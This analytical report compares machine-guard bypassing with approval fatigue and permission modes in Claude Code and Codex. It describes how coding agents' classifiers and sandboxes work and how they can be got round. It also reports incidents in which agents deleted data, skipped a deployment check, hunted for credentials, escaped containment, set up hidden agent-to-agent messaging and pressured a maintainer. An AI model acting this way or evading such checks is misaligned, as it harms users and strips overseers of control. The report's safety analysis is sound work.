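In 2004 a German research team asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, to estimate what share of the protective devices on machines were bypassed. The average estimate was 37 percent (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), a summary by members of the same team, divides this into 14 percent bypassed permanently and 23 percent temporarily. Nobody counted the devices to check these estimates. Safety specialists employed in the firms gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

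Inspectors also examined 202 machines with bypassed safeguards in metalworking firms. Many had a gate switch that registers the gate as closed when a metal tongue on the gate slides into it. If a worker unscrews the tongue, or gets a spare, and leaves it in the switch, the machine will run with the gate open. Switch makers admitted off the record that they sell considerably more tongues than switches. Bypassing a safeguard took 12 minutes on average.

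DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a follow-up survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, including 10 percent permanently. This figure is lower than the older survey's, but it is poor evidence of a decline because the older survey covered devices, mainly in metalworking, while the newer one covered machines in all industries. For wood and metalworking firms alone, the newer estimate was 39.6 percent. Still, 57 percent of the later respondents believed that bypassing had become less common.

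Respondents to the later survey most often linked bypassing to troubleshooting and clearing faults (63 percent), followed by setup (52 percent) and repair (51 percent). In 69 percent of the cases that Apfeld and colleagues examined, workers who had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic mode, so the machine ran at full speed behind a gate that no longer stopped it.

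### A job that no safe mode allowed

When Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 respondents for reasons, 43 percent of the answers concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output. Operators of the bypassed machines mentioned seeing the work better about as often as working faster.

Many of these operators had no safe way to do the job. Workers had bypassed safeguards in automatic mode on 100 of the machines, and 60 of those had no safe way to do the manual work that production required. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with safeguards bypassed in setup and other special modes. Another part of the study puts the share at 30 to 40 percent, perhaps of all 202 machines.

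One machine, built in 2001, finished large moulds. To start a job, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a point deep inside the mould. He couldn't see that point well enough through the window in the closed door. Setup mode let him open the door but limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute, and at anything below 5,000 the cutter would break when it touched the metal. So a spare tongue was kept permanently in the door switch, which made the switch register the door as closed even when it was open. Training could have taught him more about the danger, but it would not have given him a permitted way to start the job.

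Operators also rated the hazard from bypassing lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.53 against 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this to experience, because someone who has done a thing a thousand times without injury concludes that nothing ever happens. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, not all of them because of the bypass, which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that operators simply know their machines better.

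Managers often knew that workers bypassed safeguards, and nearly 60 percent of respondents in the examined firms said that their firm tolerated it. In the later survey, DGUV found that workers had bypassed safeguards on 33 percent of machines where managers tolerated it and on 22.9 percent where they didn't.

### Removing the motive under ISO 14119

ISO 14119 is the international standard on interlocking devices, such as gate switches. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the standard's third edition, defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses an interlock by hand or with readily available objects. Its examples of such objects include coins, adhesive tape and spare tongues. A designer therefore can't dismiss a coin in a switch as unforeseeable misuse.

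Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the standard's procedure:

1. The designer applies basic measures, such as fastening the switch properly.
2. The designer asks whether anybody would have an incentive to defeat the interlock. If not, no further measures are necessary.
3. If there is an incentive, the designer tries to remove or reduce it by changing the design or adding an operating mode.
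4. If that isn't possible, the designer makes defeat harder, for example by welding or bonding parts in place.

Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* lists tasks that may need their own mode, including setting, tool changing, fault finding and process observation. For the mould-finishing machine, Apfeld and colleagues suggest a mode in which the operator moves the machine by hand with the door open and some functions restricted. Manual reduced speed on a robot similarly gives a technician a permitted way to work with the gate open.

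In an amendment to the first edition, ISO (2007) already noted that alternative modes can avoid the "temptation and/or motivation" to defeat a device. The clause heading in ISO (2013) still referred to minimising "defeat possibilities", but a 2021 draft of the third edition changed this to "the motivation to defeat". The substance changed less than the heading, since the 2013 edition already included the question about motive, according to Fortress Safety.

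Special modes don't always solve the problem. Apfeld and colleagues report that operators often misuse the process observation mode, which lets a machine run with very few safeguards. Of the 100 machines bypassed in automatic mode, 40 had a safe way of doing the work, but workers bypassed the guards anyway, apparently because the guards slowed them down or blocked their view. A safe mode that is much slower than working without the guard is unlikely to remove the motive for bypassing it.

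### Prompts that people switch off or approve

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can turn them off, much as a robot operator can defeat a guard by leaving the tongue in its interlock switch. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions, the mode that approves nearly everything. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that allow shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything.

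*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These numbers can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage.

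Other users leave permission prompts on but approve almost all of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, but a plan also gives a reader more to disagree with. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they interrupt their agents. The most common reason, which 65 percent selected, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent selected a risky or destructive command. So developers may reject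 plans often because the plans are often wrong. Measuring attention requires prompts that a careful reader would certainly refuse.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the test. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also gave these commands to the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

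Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The published totals are enough to work out how the decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have helped very little.

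Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the timing at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start.

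The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, but the machine surveys give some reason to doubt this, since operators bypassed guards that protected their own hands. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

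Anthropic makes the classifier, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test. A useless classifier that blocked every command would have stopped all the dangerous ones. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The result is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers among routine prompts, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate for developers working on their own code.

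Two outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it in bypassPermissions mode. Automatic review made a bigger difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

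### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

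These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so Anthropic's figures could differ in this way even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, suppose that 10,000 sessions in each mode include six with serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 95 manual sessions in total but 250 auto sessions, the shares are 6.3 percent (6 ÷ 95) and 2.4 percent (6 ÷ 250).

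People also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may contain more serious harm partly because developers use manual approval for their most dangerous work.

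### Independent studies of approval

Outside Anthropic, researchers have mostly relied on developers' self-reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) than among the others (67 percent), and the gap could be due to chance.

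Of people who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved actions without reading them, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts, and the difference remained. But developers who inspected diffs, which list code changes line by line, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without reading the request.

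Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired. A tool that offers to stop asking after several approvals could therefore lead a tired user to grant permanent permission.

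The best evidence that people can do better comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 people who were not software professionals. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

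The rules worked worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. People asked to approve each action did at least as well as the model and, judging by Yan's figures, blocked roughly 60 percent of the overreach.

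That is far above 13.6 percent, probably in large part because the studies were designed differently. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to a developer's normal work. People seem able to judge an agent's actions when they get few prompts and can understand them.

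### What an inspector can find

People bypass guards and approve prompts without reading them for similar reasons. The safeguard takes time at every use, while the harm it prevents is rare, so people come to believe from experience that skipping it is safe. But unlike a gate switch, an approval prompt can stop protecting people without anyone disabling it, because it only works if the user reads it.

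A bypassed gate also leaves evidence that an inspector can find, such as the tongue in the switch. But Apfeld and colleagues caution that many bypasses are hard to spot and that workers can undo most of them quickly. Inspectors may find changes to a machine's software only after close analysis. An employer can look for similar evidence in an agent's settings, such as bypassPermissions or a rule that allows every command.

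A log that records only the decision can't show whether anyone read the prompt, and only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agent actions. Response times might help a little, since nobody reads a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, but an experienced developer may have good reason to approve a familiar one that quickly. An employer could learn more by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing a fake dangerous prompt, at the risk that somebody later mistakes a real one for a test.

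## Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company created auto mode as a safer alternative to turning off permission prompts or approving them without reading them. OpenAI's Codex can also use a model to review requests, but it relies more on limiting what the agent's commands can access.

### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what each mode lets the agent do without asking a person. Each mode also has its own rule for protected paths. These are files and folders that hold a project's version history or configure the agent and the user's terminal, such as `.git`, `.claude` and `.bashrc`. An agent that could edit them freely might loosen its own permissions.

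| Mode | What runs without asking a person | Writes to protected paths | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Prompt | Sensitive work |
| acceptEdits | Reading, plus editing, moving and deleting files in the project folder | Prompt | Code that the developer reviews afterwards |
| plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves | Classifier or prompt | Exploring code before changing it |
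| auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever else the classifier allows | Classifier | Long tasks |
| dontAsk | Reading, plus tools that the user has approved in advance | Denied | Automated scripts |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Allowed | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Since August 2026, Anthropic has extended the auto default from four subscription plans to every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A developer who has never chosen a mode now usually starts in auto. Scripted runs start in Manual, and because no one is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or arranged another way to approve it.

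### Who can switch modes

In a terminal, each press of Shift+Tab moves a Claude Code session to the next mode. The modes cycle from auto to Manual, acceptEdits, plan and back to auto, and entering auto needs no confirmation. If bypassPermissions is available, it comes between plan and auto, so a developer switching from plan to auto passes through the mode with the fewest checks. A tool call that arrived at that moment could run unreviewed.

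A developer can also change the mode while answering a prompt. In Manual and acceptEdits, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and removes most later prompts. On a robot, resetting a stop and starting the program are separate acts, whereas this option combines approving one action with widening the permissions for everything after it. People who are tired of prompts are the most likely to choose it.

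Approving a plan also changes the mode, because the agent then starts editing. The developer can choose to continue in auto mode or to approve each edit by hand. While the approval prompt is open, Shift+Tab approves the plan, so a developer who wants to leave plan mode without approving anything has to press Esc first.

A launch flag or a settings file sets a session's starting mode. The flag overrides the files, and the built-in default applies if neither specifies a mode. Administrators can remove the auto or bypassPermissions modes for everyone in an organisation.

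Users can't change modes by asking the agent in chat. This restriction is sensible because the agent also reads files and web pages written by strangers. If a sentence in the conversation could change the mode, an attacker might be able to plant one in a file or web page.

The agent might still try to widen its permissions by other routes, such as sending keystrokes to the terminal window where Claude Code runs or starting a second agent with the checks turned off. In auto mode, the classifier blocks both by default. This protection is weaker than the rule about chat requests because it depends on a model recognising each attempt.

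### Bypass mode and project files

A session can enter bypassPermissions only if the user made that mode available at launch, through a flag or a setting. One flag adds the mode to the Shift+Tab cycle without activating it. So the developer who left her agent running overnight could have chosen this mode at seven in the evening only if she had made it available when she started the session.

The likely reason is that the mode is safe only in certain environments. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated ones, such as a container without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. A user normally sets up such an environment before launching the agent, so launch is a sensible time to decide whether to use the mode. Requiring the decision at launch also prevents an irritated developer from removing nearly all the checks partway through a session on her own laptop.

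Making bypassPermissions available weakens plan mode in interactive terminal sessions. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. When bypassPermissions is available, Claude Code still tells the agent not to edit, but if the agent tries anyway, the edit runs without a prompt. The status bar shows plan mode in both cases. ISO's rule of one mode per selector position would prohibit such a setting on a robot.

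A project can include its own settings files, which are often downloaded with the code. Claude Code ignores auto or bypassPermissions when either is set in these files, so a stranger's project can't directly select those modes on the user's computer. If the files set bypassPermissions, the session starts in Manual, and if they set auto, Claude Code uses its built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings.

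That rule was cautious when the built-in default was Manual. Now that the default is usually auto, the rule as Anthropic documents it seems to let a project file override a developer's personal choice of Manual and put her in auto. A project can also select acceptEdits, which overrides her personal setting and lets the agent delete files in the project folder without asking. A developer who depends on Manual can avoid both problems by choosing it with the launch flag.

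### Conditions for a switch

A session can enter auto mode only if it uses a supported model and neither the administrator nor Anthropic has turned the mode off. For bypassPermissions, the user must also accept a warning once. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not run in that mode with full administrator rights unless it recognises a sandbox around it.

None of these conditions concerns the state of the work. A robot's reset takes effect only if every safeguard is working, but Claude Code doesn't require a recent backup or the absence of live passwords. It makes one check of this kind later. Before a command that would discard any work not yet saved to the project's version history, Claude Code looks for such work and shows the classifier what it finds.

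Anthropic has also relaxed its advice on isolation. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, continued to recommend using auto mode in isolated environments. By September 2026, the documentation described isolation as an extra layer of defence that auto mode does not require. The classifier improved in the meantime, but the new advice makes safety depend more on it.

### Rules and verdicts that carry over

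When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule for every shell command or every Python command. Anthropic explains that these rules would otherwise let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

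Claude Code restores the dropped rules when the session leaves auto, which can make Manual more permissive than auto for some commands. Suppose a developer has a rule allowing all Python commands and switches from auto to Manual because the next step looks risky. The agent can now run a Python script without a prompt or a classifier check.

Network permission doesn't carry over in this way. In September 2026, Claude Code could reuse the classifier's verdict on a network address for later connections, but any change of mode or rules cleared the stored verdicts. By November, it was approving addresses for one sandboxed command at a time, so a change of mode or rules had little to clear.

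A developer may also switch modes while the classifier is still checking a command. Claude Code then discards the verdict if the new mode would not have sent the command to the classifier. In Manual, the developer gets a prompt, and in dontAsk, Claude Code denies the command. Without this rule, a developer could switch to Manual to inspect the next command and see it run a second later on an approval from auto mode. A robot controller that discards its old start command after a power cut similarly prevents the robot from starting unexpectedly when power returns.

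These rules concern decisions about tool calls, so they would not by themselves stop a script that the agent had already started.

### How the action classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code handles many tool calls without the classifier. It first applies the user's remaining rules, then approves reading and editing in the project folder, with exceptions such as protected paths. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

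The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the reasoning stage reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. However, misses rose from 6.6 to 17 percent on a set of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted.

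The classifier checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally the user's request. It is supposed to judge the action's real effect, whatever the command looks like. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

Judging the user's intent is the hardest part for the classifier. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to count "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared version history.

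The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. When Claude Code itself sends the request, it removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could otherwise argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. These removals leave the classifier with less context. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

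An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instruction then looks like the user's request, even if the user never asked for anything like it. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and its report at the end. Claude Code also ignores any permission mode in the subagent's own configuration.

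Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents that went too far. One deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a shared server after misreading an instruction. Others uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic adapted five cases from the log to show what auto mode should block:

- A user asked for a clean-up of old branches. The agent tried to delete every matching branch on the server, although the user may have meant only local ones.
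- After a login error, the agent searched settings and configuration files for other credentials.
- A user asked the agent to cancel "my job". It chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.
- The agent prepared to post a script on an outside website to get help with an error.
- A safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

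These five examples are illustrations, and Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode has blocked such actions. In each one, the agent was trying to finish the user's task, so its steps look like reasonable problem-solving and are hard to catch. The agent that skipped the deployment check behaved much like the machine operators who bypassed a gate switch to get a job done.

By default, the classifier blocks an agent from destroying anything the agent did not create, unless the user has named it. The overnight agent's attempt to delete old database records would probably fall under this rule. But if the only sign that the database was live had appeared in the output of an earlier command, the classifier would not have received it.

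### When nobody can answer

After a block, Claude Code normally gives the agent a reason, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the total keeps growing through the session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either threshold.

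In an interactive session, the permission prompt stays open until the developer responds, but a scripted run usually has no prompt. Without one, Claude Code denies the action and lets the agent continue, no matter how many actions it has already blocked. In Anthropic's original design, the run ended when the number of blocked actions reached a threshold.

Letting the run continue after a block is more useful when the classifier has blocked something harmless, because one mistake doesn't waste a night's work. It also gives an agent that keeps trying more chances to reach a forbidden result. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of getting past the classifier, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one success would be 27 percent after three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 88 percent after 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that changes its approach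 after a block may never repeat the forbidden step. Still, ending the run would limit the damage from an agent that does keep trying.

If a command would delete a critical path, such as the user's home folder or the whole project, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown in both auto and bypassPermissions modes. If nobody answers, it denies the command and the session continues. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. Claude Code therefore treats no answer as a refusal, much as a robot in manual mode stops when nobody is holding the enabling device.

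On Linux and macOS, this protection covers only two delete commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of them. A database query that erased years of records would not trigger it. In bypassPermissions, a user can turn the prompt off with the launch setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. But a rule that explicitly requires a prompt still triggers one in auto mode, and the prompt has no time limit, so a single such rule can leave an overnight task waiting for hours.

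### Spoken limits and deny rules

Users often set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it. In auto mode, the classifier treats this instruction as a reason to block deployments, even if its usual rules would allow them. The limit stays in force until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met.

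However, the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at every check, since Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. If compaction removes the message that set the limit, the limit is lost. This is most likely in long sessions, which are also the ones people leave unattended.

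Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, because the rule is stored in a settings file and remains in force after compaction. But a deny rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss the same action written another way, and some add-ons can approve certain calls despite it. A limit stated in conversation covers any action the classifier recognises as a deployment, however the agent writes the command. Developers therefore have good reason to use both for limits they care about.

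Permission that a user gives in chat is deliberately narrower than a limit the user sets there. To clear a block, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The permission then covers only that action, unless the user makes it a standing permission. Some blocks remain no matter what the user says in chat.

### Two repaired faults

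Claude Code lets a developer follow and control a session on her computer from a phone or web browser. Before version 2.1.202, these sessions didn't report their permission mode, so the remote screen could show the wrong one. Prompts still followed the real mode, but a developer who saw "Manual" and received no prompts could have concluded that the agent was doing nothing that needed approval.

Part of the problem remained in September 2026. A session never reported bypassPermissions to the remote screen, so the screen kept showing the previous label when someone entered that mode at the terminal. With a label like the "other" value in the common format for robot states, the developer would at least know not to rely on the screen.

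The other fault was that, before version 2.1.251, an administrator who disabled auto mode stopped only new sessions from using it. Running sessions kept it until they ended, so an agent working overnight could have continued for hours in a mode its organisation had forbidden. Now a running session leaves auto mode when the new setting reaches it from a source the administrator controls, and it displays a message explaining why.

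### OpenAI Codex

Codex has one setting for what the agent's commands can reach and another for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these options, as they stood in May 2026:

| Setting | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | read-only | Codex can read files but not change them |
| | workspace-write | Codex can also edit files and run commands in the project folder, by default without network access |
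| | danger-full-access | No sandbox |
| Approval policy | untrusted | Codex asks before running anything except known safe commands |
| | on-request | Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| | never | Codex doesn't ask |
| | granular | Codex asks about some kinds of request and automatically rejects others |

The operating system enforces the sandbox. If a command tries to write outside the project folder, the write fails, even if the model or the user judged the command harmless. In this respect, the sandbox resembles the mechanical stops that limit a robot arm's reach. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which works independently of its permission modes.

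Turning off prompts therefore has different consequences in the two products. With the approval policy "never" and the sandbox in place, Codex does only what it can inside the project folder. Its closest equivalent to Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` is the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, which removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

Codex users can change their permission settings during a session with the `/permissions` command, or set them beforehand with flags and a configuration file. Administrators can restrict the options. OpenAI's own managed configuration, for example, permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, not full access. The default sandbox makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only, so the agent can't rewrite the configuration there.

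At launch, Codex checks whether the project folder is under version control, meaning that a system such as Git records earlier versions of the files. If so, it recommends workspace-write with approval on request; otherwise, it recommends read-only. Version control is a reasonable precondition for letting an agent edit, because the user can undo the agent's mistakes. But Codex only recommends these settings, and version control can't recover changes that nobody had saved to it.

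In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, such as passwords for downloading components. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent then works offline. Removing the secrets is closer to a lockout than a permission mode is, because the agent can't get a removed password through a forgotten rule or a mistaken approval.

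### Auto-review in Codex

If the approval policy is on-request and nobody is present, a request to leave the sandbox waits. The user can instead have a second agent review such requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox, network limits and protected folders stay the same, so turning on this reviewer carries over fewer hidden permissions than entering Claude Code's auto mode.

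Broad allow rules are a problem here too. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, whereas OpenAI advises users to write narrower ones.

The reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions where its policy permits them, and it denies critical ones. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer normally reads the agent's visible messages and tool output, and it can occasionally look up missing facts. This makes it better able to detect that a database is live, but it also gives an attacker who controls a file or web page a more direct way to influence it.

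Auto-review only evaluates actions that cross a boundary. Suppose the overnight agent were running in Codex with the default sandbox. If the database were on another server, the delete command would need network access, so it would go to the reviewer. If the database were a single file in the project folder, the command could run without review. Claude Code's auto mode would normally send a shell command to the classifier in both cases.

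After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's work on the user's latest message. In a scripted run, Claude Code would let such an agent continue.

Claude Code's running total is stricter about denials that are spread out. If every sixth reviewed action is denied, any 50 reviews contain at most nine denials, so Codex never reaches its limit. An interactive Claude Code session would reach its limit of 20 at the 120th reviewed action and go back to prompting.

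If a review times out, the action does not run, but Codex notifies the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. Auto-review also checks the retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Always-on assistants

The developer hands over to the coding agent at a clear moment, when she goes home. But an always-on assistant works unattended most of the time, so its user makes the important decisions when connecting an account or approving a login. OpenAI launched such assistants, called dots, in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer and works through the apps that its user connects.

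OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says the user chooses what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots are now enabled by default for large companies on the Enterprise plan, though administrators can opt out.

Some actions require approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot detects a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

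Logins last longer than a single task. Since December 2026, a dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the website's session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). With the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password, but this doesn't shorten the access. Somebody who approved a login to check one bill may not realise that the dot is still signed in days later. A robot's manual high-speed setting, by comparison, lapses after five minutes without use.

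For connected apps in ChatGPT, OpenAI lists up to four permission levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and, for some apps, allow all actions. None of them overrides an organisation's own policies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that if an outside event, such as a new message, starts a task that needs approval while the user is away, the task pauses until the user reviews it. The task would presumably not pause for an app's actions if the user had allowed all of them, since they would no longer need approval.

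## Agent incidents during unattended work

Nobody counts accidents with AI agents the way Layne counted robot-related deaths. An accident becomes public when a company, a testing body or a user chooses to describe it. Two of the best-known cases each rest largely on one user's account. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In early 2026, an assistant called OpenClaw deleted a user's email, reportedly after an instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working text. In both cases, the limit seems to have been an instruction to the agent that nothing outside the model enforced.

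Companies' reports have more detail, but they can come late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that one of OpenAI's models took over a wiki page so that agents could leave each other messages, and that the company kept quiet about it while it dealt with a larger incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), so the company still decides what outsiders learn.

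Organisations that ran AI agents have published accounts of three incidents that happened in 2026. All three happened in tests or training, where agents worked without a person approving each action. They can't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

| Incident | Intended limit | What enforced it | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cyber test, July | Internet only for downloading tools | Nothing | Unusual data transfers |
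| OpenAI cyber test, July | No internet | Network controls, with a shared service that agents could misuse | The shared service failed |
| OpenAI training run, September | A stored copy of the web only | A network filter with a gap | A monitoring alert |

### A British test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and gave the agents internet access.

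AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

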